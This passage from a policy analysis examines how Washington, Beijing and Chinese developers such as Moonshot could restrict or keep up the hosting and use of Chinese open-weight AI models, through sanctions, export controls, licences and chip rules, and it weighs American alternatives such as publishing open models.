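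A revenue-sharing contract has less protection than a download because Moonshot's partnerships also include services, such as checking that a host's version performs properly, and early access to unreleased models. The Treasury's sanctions regulations for Iran, for example, exclude from the exemption deals for material that does not yet exist, along with marketing and consulting services. If the Treasury wrote the same exclusions into sanctions on Moonshot, it could block much of a partnership even if a court protected the download. Payment alone does not remove the protection, since the exemption also covers commercial imports, and a host might argue that Moonshot's 30% is the price of the file.

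Congress is not bound by the limits it placed on the president. In 2024 it passed a law that threatened app stores and internet hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing TikTok under Chinese ownership, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A law against hosting Chinese models could work the same way. But the Court relied on the danger that TikTok would give China data about Americans, and an American host that does not share its customers' prompts with Moonshot gives it no such data. Congress would need a different justification, perhaps the security weaknesses that remain in some models' weights, and would have to explain why a ban was better than testing each model.

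### What Beijing could hold back

Beijing has more control over future releases because the developers are in China. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers is exempt. Open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

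The exemption covers K3 because Moonshot has already published it. K4 is not public yet, and if it fell into a restricted category, Moonshot might need a licence to publish the weights. Even a simplified process would let officials refuse or delay a release. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance while the final list is pending, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

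The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through a website, app or API. If Beijing applied the controls strictly, foreign customers could still use the best Chinese models, but only on services developers ran from China. Those services need chips under Chinese control, so the deployment-scale argument would again apply to foreign use of new models. Beijing would give up the advantage that foreign hosting offers a country short of chips.

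That is a good reason to doubt that Beijing will stop most releases. But Cheung and Wang see signs of tiered governance, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting publication of the most advanced models' weights. It might let companies publish ordinary models but hold back one with unusual hacking ability, since foreign criminals and armed forces could also download it. The commerce ministry says one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse.

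Beijing has also used its list of restricted technologies for bargaining. In August 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. Beijing could use its approval of open-weight releases in the same way during a dispute over chips, though the threat would be weak if foreign users could easily switch to other models.

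### What the developers could change

Developers can hold back their best models without a government order, as Alibaba has. Moonshot could lengthen its two-week head start on new models or stop releasing weights.

If one company stopped releasing open models, hosts could still offer models from others. They would lose their supply of new Chinese models only if most of the leading developers stopped at around the same time. Either Beijing or an industry-wide funding shortage could cause that. Otherwise, each company that stops makes open release more attractive to the rest, because their new open models face less competition for attention.

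Developers can also tighten the licence on their next model, as Moonshot did with K3, but they can't easily change the terms of one they have already released. Alibaba has published many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users permanent and irrevocable rights as long as they follow its terms. Airbnb would keep its right to use such a model even if Alibaba changed its policy.

### What would keep running

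| What someone might want to stop | Who could stop it | What would weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of new weights | The developer or Beijing | Other developers may keep publishing |
| Contracts between developers and American hosts | Washington, through sanctions | Permissively licensed models need no contract |
| Paid hosting by American companies | Washington, probably with a new law | Customers can use hosts elsewhere |
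| Paid hosting in other countries | Local governments, or Washington through chip licences | Many of the chips are already installed |
| Use of copies already downloaded | Nobody, in practice | Nothing, but the models go out of date |

The US government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models. But Alibaba's ModelScope site carries many of them, and anyone who already has the files can pass them on. The programs that run the models are free too, so a Bulgarian supercomputing centre with a copy of Kimi K2.5 needs nothing further from the United States or China to keep using it.

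A ban on American hosts would stop much of the convenient access but might not reduce total use by much. The six non-Chinese hosts that served most of the older V4.1 Flash's traffic on OpenRouter needed only about 700 H100s to do so, and a European company or DeepSeek could supply that many. American customers would find it harder to switch to foreign hosts if the law also punished users, but the US government would struggle to enforce such a law against customers in Brazil.

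Some of those customers would switch to the developers' own services, where the developers receive the full price and the customers' prompts. A ban meant to weaken Chinese developers could therefore bring them more money and data, if they had enough chips to serve the new customers.

Chinese hosts may not have enough chips to serve models as large as K3, and the remote-access rule makes it harder for Moonshot to rent more. A ban on American hosts would therefore reduce use of K3 much more than use of DeepSeek's smaller model, and the rule would make the ban more effective.

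The US government might be able to regulate hosts in other countries through their chips. Nearly all of these hosts use American-designed chips, and under the November rule BIS claims authority over changes in how a data centre uses its chips, even if the current owner did not take part in the original purchase. BIS could try to write a similar rule requiring a licence to serve certain Chinese models. The government would then not have to prove that a downloaded file was an illegal import, but it would probably face a free-speech challenge in American courts. It would also have to find out which models foreign companies were running.

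Even the owner of a data centre would find it difficult to enforce a ban on Chinese models. Amazon can remove DeepSeek from Bedrock, but it also rents out servers on which customers can install any model they like. To enforce a ban there, it would have to inspect its customers' private work. Derivatives are also hard to recognise because they can have new names and altered weights. Cursor's customers had trouble recognising Composer 2 as a derivative, and US officials would have as much trouble.

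### Exporting chips without spreading Chinese models

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick describe a conflict between exporting American chips and promoting American models, and it is hard to avoid. The owner of a new data centre in Brazil earns money when its Nvidia chips are busy, whichever country's model they run, and Chinese models are often the cheapest good ones available. Nvidia also publishes resources that help customers run Chinese models.

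One response is to publish better American open models. This relies on hosts and customers being able to switch models easily, which is also why their dependence on Chinese models is shallow. If an American model were as good as DeepSeek's and as cheap to run, a host could add it within days, and many customers would probably try it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super are already downloaded unusually often for models of their size.

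The cost would be modest for a government. At Kotasthane and colleagues' estimate of $200 million each, three frontier models a year would cost $600 million, about an eighth of what Congress has provided to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. OpenAI and Anthropic would undercut their own paid models by publishing good open-weight ones. Nvidia has more reason to publish such models because it makes money when customers buy chips to run them.

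Releasing open American models would help them compete for foreign users, but Chinese companies could also download them, run them on their own chips and study them while training new ones. China would therefore benefit from any advance in the published models.

A second option is for the US government to put conditions on hosts, such as requiring them to name the model behind each product, test agents for known security weaknesses or stop paying developers it has sanctioned. It could also grant chip licences in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil only if buyers agree not to serve Chinese models. Buyers would have few alternatives for now, because Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad. But this condition would make American chips less attractive and, over time, give foreign governments a reason to want Chinese ones. Disclosure and security testing would have fewer drawbacks and would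 be useful for models from any country.

The third answer is to accept the arrangement, even though American AI companies lose sales and China gains goodwill and royalties. American hosts would keep most of the money, and Washington could still intervene later. Washington could also block only the royalties by banning payments to certain developers while keeping free downloads legal. American hosts could then still serve permissively licensed models, and Moonshot would have to decide whether to let them use K3's successor for free or keep it closed.
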